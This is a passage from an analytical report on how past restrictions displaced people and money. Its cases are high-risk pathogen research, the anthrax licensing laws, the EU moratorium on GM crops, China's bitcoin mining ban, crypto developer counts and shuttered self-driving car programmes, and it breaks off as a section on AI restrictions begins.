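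Scientists who want to continue the banned work have fewer places to go than stem cell researchers had. Private funding is still legal, although the government is considering rules for it too. But a university that takes federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, and it can lose the federal money for up to five years if it breaks the reporting rules. Few universities are likely to take that risk for one laboratory. Researchers in other countries can continue with their own governments' money if those governments allow it.

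It is still unclear which projects will resume. Under the NIH's July notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every flagged project stays paused until the NIH sets its own detailed requirements. The government had 90 days to create the review body and 120 to publish guidance (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Both deadlines had passed by late November, and in early December there was no sign that the suspensions had ended.

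Some projects have therefore been idle for about 17 months. That is less than half as long as the 2014 pause, but long enough to use up much of a postdoc's contract. There is no count yet of where the people on these projects went.

The vague wording may also affect people who never had a grant suspended. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even some scientists who favour tighter control worry about the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of the best-known advocates of stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". A young microbiologist who can't tell whether the policy restricts a project has good reason to choose another subject, and that choice won't appear in any list of suspended awards.

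### Licensing after the anthrax attacks

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, which required laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens to register, keep detailed records and submit staff to background checks. The legislation also barred some people, including citizens of certain countries, from handling the pathogens. Some institutions gave up such work, including Iowa State University, which destroyed its anthrax strains in October 2001, before either law had passed.

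Most researchers stayed in the field, and new ones joined. M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the laws' effects in 2010. They tracked papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on a bacterium that the laws did not cover. After 2002, the number of papers rose, as did the number of authors and the flow of new authors. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax.

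The cost of each paper rose much faster. Anthrax research produced 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards, Casman told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). For Ebola the number fell from 14 to six, while the figure for the comparison bacterium stayed the same, according to Discover magazine. The last two columns show these figures as the average cost of a paper.

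| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

Total output could still rise because the government was greatly increasing funding at the same time. If a budget grows tenfold while papers per million dollars fall from 17 to three, the field publishes about 1.8 times as many papers. Licensing combined with generous funding led to more of this research.

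The same surge in funding makes the figures hard to interpret. Some of the extra cost clearly came from the rules. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes them as adding many procedural steps and limiting who could work with the microbes. But in any field, a budget that grows very quickly buys less per dollar. Secure laboratories take years to build, grants count as spending long before they lead to papers, and some of the money goes to higher pay, as Goolsbee's work on research spending suggests. The government also wanted vaccines and drugs, which cost money but produce few papers. Funding for the comparison bacterium did not surge, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The fivefold rise for anthrax is best read as an upper limit on what the rules cost.

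### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From October 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until stricter laws were in place. The de facto moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. Farming hardly changed afterwards, and only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, is still grown in Europe, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 the law has let individual countries ban cultivation even of approved crops, and more than half of them have.

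Laboratory research and field trials with permission stayed legal throughout, but applications to hold trials fell by 76% between 1998 and the early 2000s, according to a 2003 review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In a survey for the review, 61% of companies had cancelled a research project on genetically modified organisms within the previous four years, compared with 39% of all respondents, who included universities and public institutes. The United States authorised 1,194 field releases in 2002, its highest number up to then.

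The block on approvals was only one cause of the collapse. Activists tore up trial plots, and supermarkets and food companies removed modified ingredients from their products in 1999, which destroyed much of the market regardless of what regulators did. Survey respondents blamed both the unclear legal position and uncertain demand. The two causes reinforced each other, and no study has cleanly separated their effects.

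Companies moved in stages. The Swiss company Syngenta announced in 2004 that it would concentrate its crop biotechnology research in North Carolina and run down the work at its British site. The seed company KWS stayed in Germany but worked with the American company Monsanto to develop a herbicide-tolerant sugar beet, which American farmers adopted within a few years.

BASF, the German chemicals company, persisted longest. It spent more than a decade seeking approval for Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use, and won it in 2010, but hardly anyone planted the potato. In January 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh in North Carolina, and stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers. It closed two smaller sites, in Germany and Sweden, and cut 140 jobs in Europe. The company blamed a lack of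 acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. It kept research centres in Ghent and Berlin, so even this well-known departure was partial.

A headquarters can move without its scientists, and there is little evidence of where they went. Some probably went to Raleigh, and others could move into conventional breeding, which increasingly uses DNA tests to choose parent plants. European universities kept modifying plants in greenhouses, because this is a standard way to find out what genes do. The restriction therefore mostly affected the step from laboratory to farm, where companies had done most of the work.

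Newer gene-editing methods might have avoided the rules, since many make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. But in July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same law. Over a third of the companies in a survey by Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, said they had stopped or cut back gene-editing work as a result. Euroseeds was campaigning to change the law, so its members had a reason to stress the damage. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose edits could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. It is uncertain whether companies will bring research back after more than 25 years, because their trial sites, specialist staff and main customers are now elsewhere.

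### Why some restrictions left a lasting mark

The length of a restriction matters mainly because teams break up during long ones. A laboratory can wait seven months, and a few established virologists with other grants could wait three years, but a company can't keep a crop division for decades without a crop to sell. Long restrictions also tend to have strong public opposition behind them, so their length is partly a symptom of that opposition. Europe's crop moratorium doesn't fit neatly into the division some commentators make between moratoriums that governments soon lift and those that become permanent, because the formal block ended after about six years and the industry still didn't recover.

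Market access explains more of the difference between Genentech and BASF. Genentech could expect to sell insulin everywhere once it met the safety rules, so investors funded the work. BASF had an approved potato that nobody wanted to grow. Companies can treat a funding gap or a safety rule as a temporary cost, but they have little reason to continue research where they can't sell the results. University research depends on grants, so it can survive the loss of a market and resume soon after a funder restores the grants.

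The 1974 agreement was international, so scientists could not do the two kinds of experiment by moving to another country. It was also easy to follow, since a few dozen laboratories only had to wait for a meeting that was already scheduled. Once the rules differed between countries, Gilbert's team went abroad to do its experiment. Countries never reached such an agreement on genetically modified crops. By the late 1990s, farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were planting them on a large scale. Those three governments challenged the European moratorium at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

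Whether scientists can find a substitute for restricted work depends on how the rule defines that work. The requirements in the 1976 guidelines depended largely on where DNA came from, so Genentech could avoid the strictest ones by making its own. A virologist affected by the 2014 pause could have switched to a virus that the pause did not name. The 2026 policy closes both kinds of gap because it defines banned work by its outcome, which is also why scientists find it vague. It still lets researchers use federal money to design new forms of a pathogen on a computer, provided no country or institution of concern takes part, but not to build a dangerous one in a laboratory. Those designs could make the banned experiments easier for anyone who is free to do them.

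## Where did miners, developers and money go when cryptocurrency was restricted?

Researchers can track where bitcoin mining went month by month, whereas hardly anyone counted where displaced biologists went. Miners run specialised computers that race to guess a number, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. Anyone can estimate the miners' total computing power from how fast blocks appear and how hard the guessing is. Miners share their winnings in pools, and pool operators can see their members' internet addresses, which give a rough location.

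### China's ban on mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). China's share of mining had already been falling for nearly two years. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks where mining takes place, and its figures appear in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) and in later updates. The last row of the table comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses a different method.

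| Share of world computing power | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | about 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

More than half of the 54-point fall between 2019 and 2022 came before the ban, so comparing those two years would overstate the ban's effect.

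Chinese miners were also used to moving. Each year many took their machines from Xinjiang in the north to Sichuan in the south for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power was cheap. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% over the season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Moving abroad took longer, but the machines work anywhere with electricity and an internet connection.

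The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by 38% in June 2021. That was roughly China's share before the ban, so Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, infers that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. On the lowest day, 27 June, the network made 57 billion billion guesses per second, or 57 exahashes per second (EH/s). According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it reached 194 EH/s on 21 December, just under six months later, which was close to the level before the ban. It then reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

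Bitcoin's rules explain part of that speed. The software pays a fixed number of new coins for each block, and it makes the guessing easier when computing power falls. If 38% of the power disappears, each remaining machine can soon expect about 61% more coins for the same electricity, because the same reward is divided among fewer machines. That gave miners elsewhere a strong reason to expand. The ban also didn't stop companies from making the machines. Three manufacturers, all founded in China, have over 99% of that market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Few lines of research replace lost effort so automatically, because a scientist who leaves a field doesn't automatically raise everyone else's income, so mining is probably close to the hardest activity to reduce with a ban in one country.

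Without the ban, the network's computing power would probably have been well above 194 EH/s by December 2021, rather than just back at its old level. It had been growing before June, from about 149 EH/s in January, and bitcoin's price reached a new record in November. Nobody can say how much higher it would have been, because manufacturers could supply only so many machines.

The Cambridge centre cites research by Alex de Vries and colleagues suggesting that China's mining ban increased bitcoin's environmental damage. Some of the mining that China lost had run on hydroelectric power in Sichuan, while miners in other countries often used coal or gas.

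Kazakhstan, which borders China and is rich in energy, was at first one of the main destinations for miners. Its mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts followed, then a week-long internet shutdown during unrest in January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered operations. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. A wave of relocation can create problems that lead the new host to impose its own restrictions.

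### Covert mining and the limits of the data

China's reported mining stayed at about zero through July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, 22% of the world total. The Cambridge centre doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid their locations by routing their connections through foreign proxy services, then switched back to faster Chinese proxies as the risk seemed to fade.

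The centre's totals support this explanation. World computing power rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, roughly half of China's apparent gain. The other 14 EH/s or so must already have been running in August but counted under other countries, unless miners abroad switched off that much during a boom. So the reported zero for China that summer was false, and some of the apparent relocation after the ban never happened.

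These figures have other weaknesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the estimates extrapolate from a few mining pools, which together handled between 32% and 38% of the world's computing power used for mining. Most of these pools once had their headquarters in China. Germany and Ireland appeared on the map with several per cent each, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country. Miners usually have a reason to connect through a nearby server, because even a fraction of a second's delay can cost them a reward. But the location data are least reliable just after a ban, when miners have the most reason to hide where they are.

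Surveys of mining companies can also misrepresent where mining happens. Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of the world's mining power, and they reported 75.4% of their activity in the United States. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the American share of global mining power at 37.8% at the end of 2025. Most of the survey's respondents were American, and covert miners in China were unlikely to respond.

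Estimates of China's recent share of Bitcoin mining agree more closely. Hashrate Index put it at 14% in October 2025, the third-largest in the world. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20%, according to TodayOnChain's *China Returns as Third Largest BTC Mining Hub With a 14% Share*. Miners told Reuters they were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces. By mid-2026 the share had fallen to 12.2%, a drop Philpot links to enforcement in Xinjiang.

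That 12.2% amounts to about 115 EH/s. Before the ban, China had 46% of a network of roughly 194 EH/s, or about 90 EH/s, so its illegal miners now seem to have more computing power than its legal miners had. But newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so the industry may well be smaller in machines and power use. The ban has probably kept mining in China well below what it would have been, but it hasn't ended it. A government can also exempt its own mining from a ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated mining grew by about a fifth that quarter, most likely because the state runs most of the machines.

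### Did regulation drive developers out of the United States?

Cryptocurrency developers have no machines to ship, so they should find it easier than miners to leave a country whose rules they dislike. Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, counts developers using publicly posted code and the locations in their online profiles. According to its report *The US Continues to Lose Its Share of Crypto Developers*, the American share fell from 40% in 2018 to 26% at the end of 2023.

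Maria Shen, a partner at the firm, attributed much of the decline to uncertainty created by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and some of it to the industry's spread around the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Open-source developers fled crypto in 2023*, quotes her as saying that worries about regulation push founders to consider a strategy outside the country. Her account is evidence of what founders were thinking, and it comes from an investor who would gain from friendlier rules.

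The SEC can't be the reason that Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada were also among the countries that lost the most share. India, Nigeria, France and Argentina gained the most. The older centres (North America, northern and western Europe, east Asia, and Australia and the Pacific) lost 23 percentage points in total. The United States accounted for 14 of those, but it had started with by far the largest share.

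The American share of crypto developers can fall without anyone leaving. Suppose a field has 100 developers, 40 of them American, and grows to 154 while the number of Americans stays the same. The American share falls from 40% to 26%, which is the decline Electric Capital measured. The actual field grew by 66% in the three years to autumn 2023, despite a sharp drop in the last year, according to Blockworks' *New crypto developers are leaving too soon*. Growth abroad could therefore account for the whole decline. Regulation may still have persuaded some Americans to emigrate, or some foreigners not to come, but these counts can't distinguish them from developers who started work in Lagos or Bangalore and never considered the United States.

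The location data are also incomplete. In the data behind BitKE's *Blockchain Developer Geography Analysis March 2023* (2023), only about a quarter of developers could be matched to a country, since 35% gave any location and 70% of those named a recognisable country. BitKE found that the American share of developers fell by about two percentage points a year from 2017. Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) then put that share at 19%, seven points below the firm's figure for less than a year earlier. A change in the data probably explains much of that sudden drop, since the later analysis covered developers active at any time since 2009.

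### The fall in activity in 2025 and 2026

Far more developers seem to have disappeared from cryptocurrency after 2024 than during the years of disputes with the SEC. *Crypto code commits fall 75% as developers move to AI projects* (Reynolds, CoinDesk, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Artemis. Weekly commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a shared project, fell from about 850,000 in early 2025 to 210,000 in March 2026, and active developers fell by 56% to around 4,600. Traders Union's *Crypto developer activity drops 75% to one-year low* gives a starting figure of 8,700 developers, also from Artemis, which makes the fall 47%.

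New rules are an unlikely cause, because American policy became friendlier over this period. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. AI was the obvious attraction, and by one count it received almost half of the world's venture money in 2025. Reynolds reports that the number of projects using language model toolkits grew by 178% in a year, to 1.1 million. But that growth is weak evidence of where cryptocurrency developers went. Generative AI projects had more than a million contributors a month, so the total would have risen by only about half a per cent if all the missing developers had joined them. Nobody has published a count that follows individual programmers from one field to the other.

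Falling prices are at least as good an explanation for part of the drop in developer numbers. Many projects pay developers in their own tokens or from funds held in those tokens. Bitcoin, whose price other tokens tend to follow, peaked in October 2025 and had lost about half its value by mid-2026. The number of developers on Ethereum, the largest platform for cryptocurrency software, fell by 34% in the three months to March 2026, which means that much of the year's decline came after prices began to fall.

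The last downturn followed a similar pattern. The number of new developers fell from about 5,200 a month in November 2021 to 1,700 in September 2023, and the people who left were mostly newcomers who had written about a quarter of the code. In the latest fall, losses were again heaviest among part-timers and people with less than a year's experience. The number of developers with more than two years in the field grew by about 27% in a year, and they now make roughly 70% of commits. Much of the apparent exodus therefore consists of people who had only recently started, or who would have started in a better year.

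Some of the missing work may be continuing in private code. An investor at the venture firm Dragonfly, quoted in BeInCrypto's *Why crypto developers are working less*, lists a move to closed-source code among the causes of the decline, along with lower token prices and the shift of attention to AI. Artemis counts work in open projects, so its figures leave out teams that keep working after making their code private, and no one knows how many teams have done this.

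AI coding tools might reduce the number of developers by letting a smaller team do the same work, but they don't explain the fall in crypto commits, because they have sharply increased commits almost everywhere else. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that monthly commits on GitHub, where most open projects keep their code, rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) also links the year's record activity to developers working with AI agents.

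Commits are a poor measure of human effort. Going by the Artemis figures, each cryptocurrency developer made about 100 commits a week at the start of the period, or one every 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, and fewer than 50 at the end. Automated accounts probably produced many of the early commits. The number of developers is a better measure, and it suggests that visible work fell by about half. AI and low prices both contributed, but the data don't show how much each did.

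### From mining bitcoin to hosting AI

Mining companies' move into AI is much better documented, because they announce their contracts. In mid-2024, the firms in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey used 98% of their power capacity for bitcoin. Two years later, publicly listed miners had announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and some expected to earn most of their 2026 revenue from work other than mining.

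No rule forced these miners out, but mining became less profitable as AI companies ran short of sites with enough electricity. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported that total costs exceeded revenue at most listed miners by December 2025. Several companies have since paid for AI chips by selling bitcoin they had saved.

In November 2025, Cipher Mining agreed to lease space and power to Amazon's cloud computing business for 15 years, for about $5.5 billion. That month IREN, another miner, agreed to supply Microsoft with the computing itself from its site in Childress, Texas, for five years and $9.7 billion. To do this, it ordered about $5.8 billion of AI chips and related equipment from Dell. IREN's existing assets were valuable mainly because they let it power those chips sooner than a company still waiting for a grid connection could.

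Companies can therefore reuse the land, the substations and the grid connection. They often have to rebuild the buildings, because mining machines run in simple sheds cooled by fans, while the newest AI chips usually need liquid cooling, backup power and fast network links. Mining machines can only mine, so a company that no longer wants them can switch them off, scrap them or sell them to a miner with cheaper electricity. In 2021, by contrast, Chinese miners could ship their machines abroad but had to leave their sites and power contracts behind.

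Some machines seem to be changing owners or moving to other countries. Worldwide mining power fell from about 1,066 EH/s in early 2026 to 940 EH/s by the third quarter, but it was higher than a year earlier in Paraguay, Ethiopia and Laos, which have cheap hydroelectric power. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), from an investment firm that holds bitcoin, calls state-owned miners the natural successors to the American companies that are leaving.

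American mining fell from 375 to 345 EH/s in a single quarter of 2026. At the industry's average efficiency in mid-2024, the lost 30 EH/s would draw about 850 megawatts, enough for a very large AI data centre. The real figure may be higher, because the least efficient machines stop first. Philpot attributes the fall partly to unprofitable machines being switched off and partly to sites converting to AI, but doesn't say how much is due to each. A miner can restart an idle machine within hours when the price of bitcoin recovers, while a site on a 15-year lease to Amazon is out of mining until about 2040.

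## Where did engineers and money go when self-driving car programmes were stopped?

Self-driving car companies employ software and robotics engineers whose skills other AI companies can use, which makes them a closer parallel to AI development than bitcoin miners or stem cell laboratories. But most closures had commercial causes. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their jointly controlled company Argo AI in October 2022 because profits looked too distant. General Motors ended the robotaxi (driverless taxi) work of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, mainly because of the cost. Regulators stopped work directly in two well-known cases, both in California. The state took Uber's test cars off the road in December 2016 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

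### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was testing in San Francisco without the required state permit. Less than 24 hours after Uber announced that it had withdrawn the cars, it was sending them to Arizona by truck, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. Arizona required no special permit, only the registration that any car needs, according to its transport department's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016). "California may not want you, but we do," said Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, in a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016).

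Uber's tests were easier to move than most kinds of work, because they needed only trucks and public roads, and its engineers could go on writing the software wherever they already worked. The DMV had not banned the work, and it offered to help Uber get a permit as quickly as possible, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber was therefore avoiding an approval process, which is a much smaller obstacle than a ban. It expected to expand its Arizona tests within weeks, so the revocation delayed the testing slightly and moved it to a state with less oversight.

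In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona, and Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's tests there. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

### Why Cruise stopped everywhere

On 2 October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver because, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and the DMV told it how to apply for its permits back.

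Cruise had staff in Phoenix and Austin, so it could have tried to move its work to another state, as Uber did. Instead it suspended its entire fleet. Moving doesn't help much when a company is accused of running dangerous cars and hiding the facts, because riders and officials in other states hear the same accusation.

A milder version happened in November 2026. After California banned freeway driving by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving across the United States (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). In both cases, the net effect of one state's action was larger than the activity it stopped in that state. Companies avoided the rule when it only required paperwork and voluntarily extended it when it concerned safety, though three cases are too few to prove a general pattern.

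Cruise cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, in December 2023. It hired new executives and planned a return, but a year later GM stopped funding robotaxis. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise's finances support that explanation. It had lost more than $10 billion and brought in less than $500 million since GM bought control in 2016, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*.

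Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, finds it hard to ignore the crash that kept Cruise's robotaxis out of service for more than a year. The suspension probably hastened GM's exit, because Cruise kept spending with almost no income while Waymo expanded. But Ford and Volkswagen had abandoned Argo two years earlier without any suspension, so GM might well have left anyway.

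### How many people moved, and where

Argo AI had more than 2,000 workers a few months before it closed. Ford hired about 550 of them for Latitude AI, a subsidiary working on driver assistance, in which the car does some of the driving but a person stays ready to take over. Ford announced the subsidiary in March 2023, five months after the closure, and said the team had carried over its software tools and much of its experience. Argo's founders, Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander, hired another 40 to 50 people for a new self-driving company in Pittsburgh, according to Transport Topics' *Founders of Defunct Argo AI Launch New Self-Driving Startup*. Reports at the time said it was expected to focus on trucking and ride-hailing.

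Those two groups make up about 30% of Argo's staff. Volkswagen also planned to hire some, but the remaining 1,400 or so include people who joined rivals, left the field or spent months looking for work, in unknown proportions. Local job losses don't show those proportions either. OTMA's *Pittsburgh autonomous vehicle startup Argo AI shuts down* (2022) reports that nearly 700 jobs ended in the Pittsburgh region, but Latitude is also based in Pittsburgh, so some of those who lost their jobs probably went to work there.

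Cruise had 4,000 employees at its peak and about 2,300 when GM ended the robotaxi work. In February 2025 it cut about half of those who remained. Around 88% of the staff it kept worked in engineering or related jobs, according to Wessling (2025), in *Cruise cuts nearly half of staff as GM focuses on consumer AVs*. These roughly 1,000 people, a quarter of the peak workforce, moved to the team behind Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, though some left after finishing their transition work. A robotaxi service also needs people to manage the cars, repair them and help them remotely when they get stuck, and a driver-assistance team has much less use for those skills. Engineers were therefore more likely than other staff to be redirected within GM rather than have to find a new employer.

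Official filings cover only part of the Cruise layoffs and don't record where anyone went next. Gazetteer SF's *Cruise still isn't done with layoffs* counted 373 reported cuts among San Francisco staff, with more filings to come.

The best evidence on the engineers who left Cruise comes from GM's attempt to get them back. By mid-2026 GM had rehired more than 100, including senior managers in their old roles, The Information reported. They came from companies including the chip designer Nvidia, Uber and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *GM Stock Climbs As Former Cruise Team Reportedly Returns*. Even if all of them were among the 1,000 or more people cut in 2025, they would make up about a tenth of that group. They may also be unrepresentative, because GM recruited people who still wanted to build self-driving cars. But their return shows that engineers can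 keep their skills for at least 18 months by working in related jobs. If a temporary restriction on an AI technique ended after a similar period, many of the researchers it had displaced could probably resume the work quickly.

Some people took their experience into robotics. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise who left after the crash, started The Bot Company in 2024 to build household robots. Boris Sofman, who had led engineering on Waymo's trucking programme, co-founded Bedrock Robotics to automate excavators after Waymo shelved the trucks in 2023. A driverless excavator needs much of the same technology as a driverless truck, including software that recognises obstacles and plans a path around them. Reporters follow founders far more closely than ordinary engineers, so these examples show that such moves are possible but not how common they are. The evidence on moves into general AI has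 the same limitation, and the counts from Argo and Cruise do not cover them.

### The money went less far than the people

Argo had raised $3.6 billion and had already spent most of it on salaries, software and test vehicles. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo closed. The half-finished driverless system was worth little to anyone else (an example of asset specificity), and Argo couldn't find new investors. Ford lost less than it wrote off, because it kept some of the technology and hired a quarter of Argo's staff.

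When Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving unit, Argo AI, Ford moved its future spending to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Its chief financial officer had concluded that a return on full self-driving was more than five years away, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). Volkswagen kept its plan for a self-driving ride service in Hamburg and looked to another partner for the technology. Earlier that month, it had announced a €2.4 billion deal with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company. The deal came before the closure, so it can't be counted as money that the closure released, but both decisions fit a preference for buying the technology from others.

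GM expected the restructuring to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year. It presented this as a saving and did not promise the money to another research project. That fits Popp and Newell's finding that car companies' research projects don't seem to compete for a fixed budget. Much of the money therefore probably left research, even though hundreds of engineers stayed in research jobs.

### Did driverless taxis slow down?

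Argo and Cruise stopped work on driverless taxis, but the industry as a whole grew quickly. Waymo provided more than 150,000 rides a week in early 2025, when Cruise was laying off half its staff. A year later Waymo provided more than 400,000, and by October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors early in 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

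Argo's plans give a rough idea of what its closure delayed. In 2021 it intended to put 1,000 robotaxis on the road, starting in Miami and then Austin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022). Bloomberg estimates from September 2026, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), put Waymo's fleets at more than 200 cars in Miami and more than 300 in Austin. Five years after Argo announced its plan, Waymo had about half of Argo's planned 1,000 cars in those two cities. Companies in this industry have often missed their targets, so Argo might not have done better.

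The same estimates imply that Waymo had at least 3,600 cars, including more than 2,100 in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas and more than 500 in Phoenix. The leading company thus has most of its cars in California, even though that state has the strictest permit system of those discussed here and Arizona courted companies that disliked it. California's large, wealthy market evidently mattered more than the burden of getting permits. Uber's quick departure in 2016 was therefore a poor predictor of where the industry would settle.

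Waymo's growth shows that robotaxi development as a whole did not collapse after two of its largest developers left. It can't show how the closures affected the industry, because there is no comparable American industry without them. The closures may have helped Waymo by removing competitors and releasing experienced staff, and may also have slowed the field by removing two companies that were trying other designs. Waymo also contributed to one of the closures, since GM cited competition as a reason for leaving and Waymo was its main competitor.

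Waymo's finances also suggest that GM and Ford had reason to worry about costs. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Few companies can afford such losses, so the field may depend on one or two wealthy owners. A restriction that caused one of them to withdraw would have a much larger effect than it would in a field with dozens of developers.

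California's records also show that Waymo kept investing in cars while part of its service was stopped. It halted freeway driving in the spring of 2026 and began to resume it at the end of July. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's rides in the state fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record 357,000 in September. In the third quarter its growing fleet drove 18% more miles than in the second but carried 3% fewer rides, and almost half of those miles were without a passenger. Hubbard thinks some of the empty driving may be due to preparation for new areas, the pause itself, and a fleet growing faster than demand. The added cars left Waymo ready to expand as soon as the freeways reopened.

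### From driverless cars to driver assistance and back

Driver assistance counts as redirection, but much of the work still helps the driverless line, because both need software that recognises pedestrians, predicts what other drivers will do and chooses a safe path. GM's rehired engineers are working on an electric Cadillac, due in 2028, that will let its driver look away from the road on highways. GM plans to extend this to cities and eventually to cars that need nobody in the driver's seat, which it would sell to private owners instead of running as taxis. The team that GM moved away from driverless cars in 2025 is therefore still working towards them, but more slowly, so counting its engineers as lost to the driverless line would underestimate the spillback.

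Engineers could make these moves easily because work on driver assistance, trucks or excavators uses most of the same knowledge as work on robotaxis. The same is true for researchers who switch between types of AI model, but not for biomedical scientists who take up a distant topic.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to the effects of a ban. Driverless cars remained legal after Argo and Cruise closed, so engineers who wanted to continue could join Waymo or Zoox or start their own company. A national ban would remove those options, leaving fewer people working on the restricted line at home and giving the most committed ones more reason to go abroad. Ford and GM gave up because they no longer expected a good return, so they had no reason to fund the work in another country. If a ban stopped a profitable line of AI, investors could still expect a good return wherever the work remained legal,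 so more of them would probably try to move their money abroad.

Timing also helped the engineers, because many of them lost their jobs during a boom in AI hiring. If a restriction covered enough of the AI industry to reduce hiring in general, people with the same skills would find it harder to get another job.

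## What has happened so far when a part of AI itself was restricted?

Engineers who left Argo and Cruise could take their skills to almost any AI company, because no rule had closed off part of AI itself. Since 2018, several restrictions have closed off parts of AI on a limited scale. The United States has controlled which chips China can buy. Three large companies said they would not sell face recognition to American police. Google gave up a military contract in 2018, and in 2026 the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days. None of these measures capped the training of large models, which some proposals for a pause would do. Most of the evidence is about chips, contracts and customers, and very little is about researchers.

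### Chips for China

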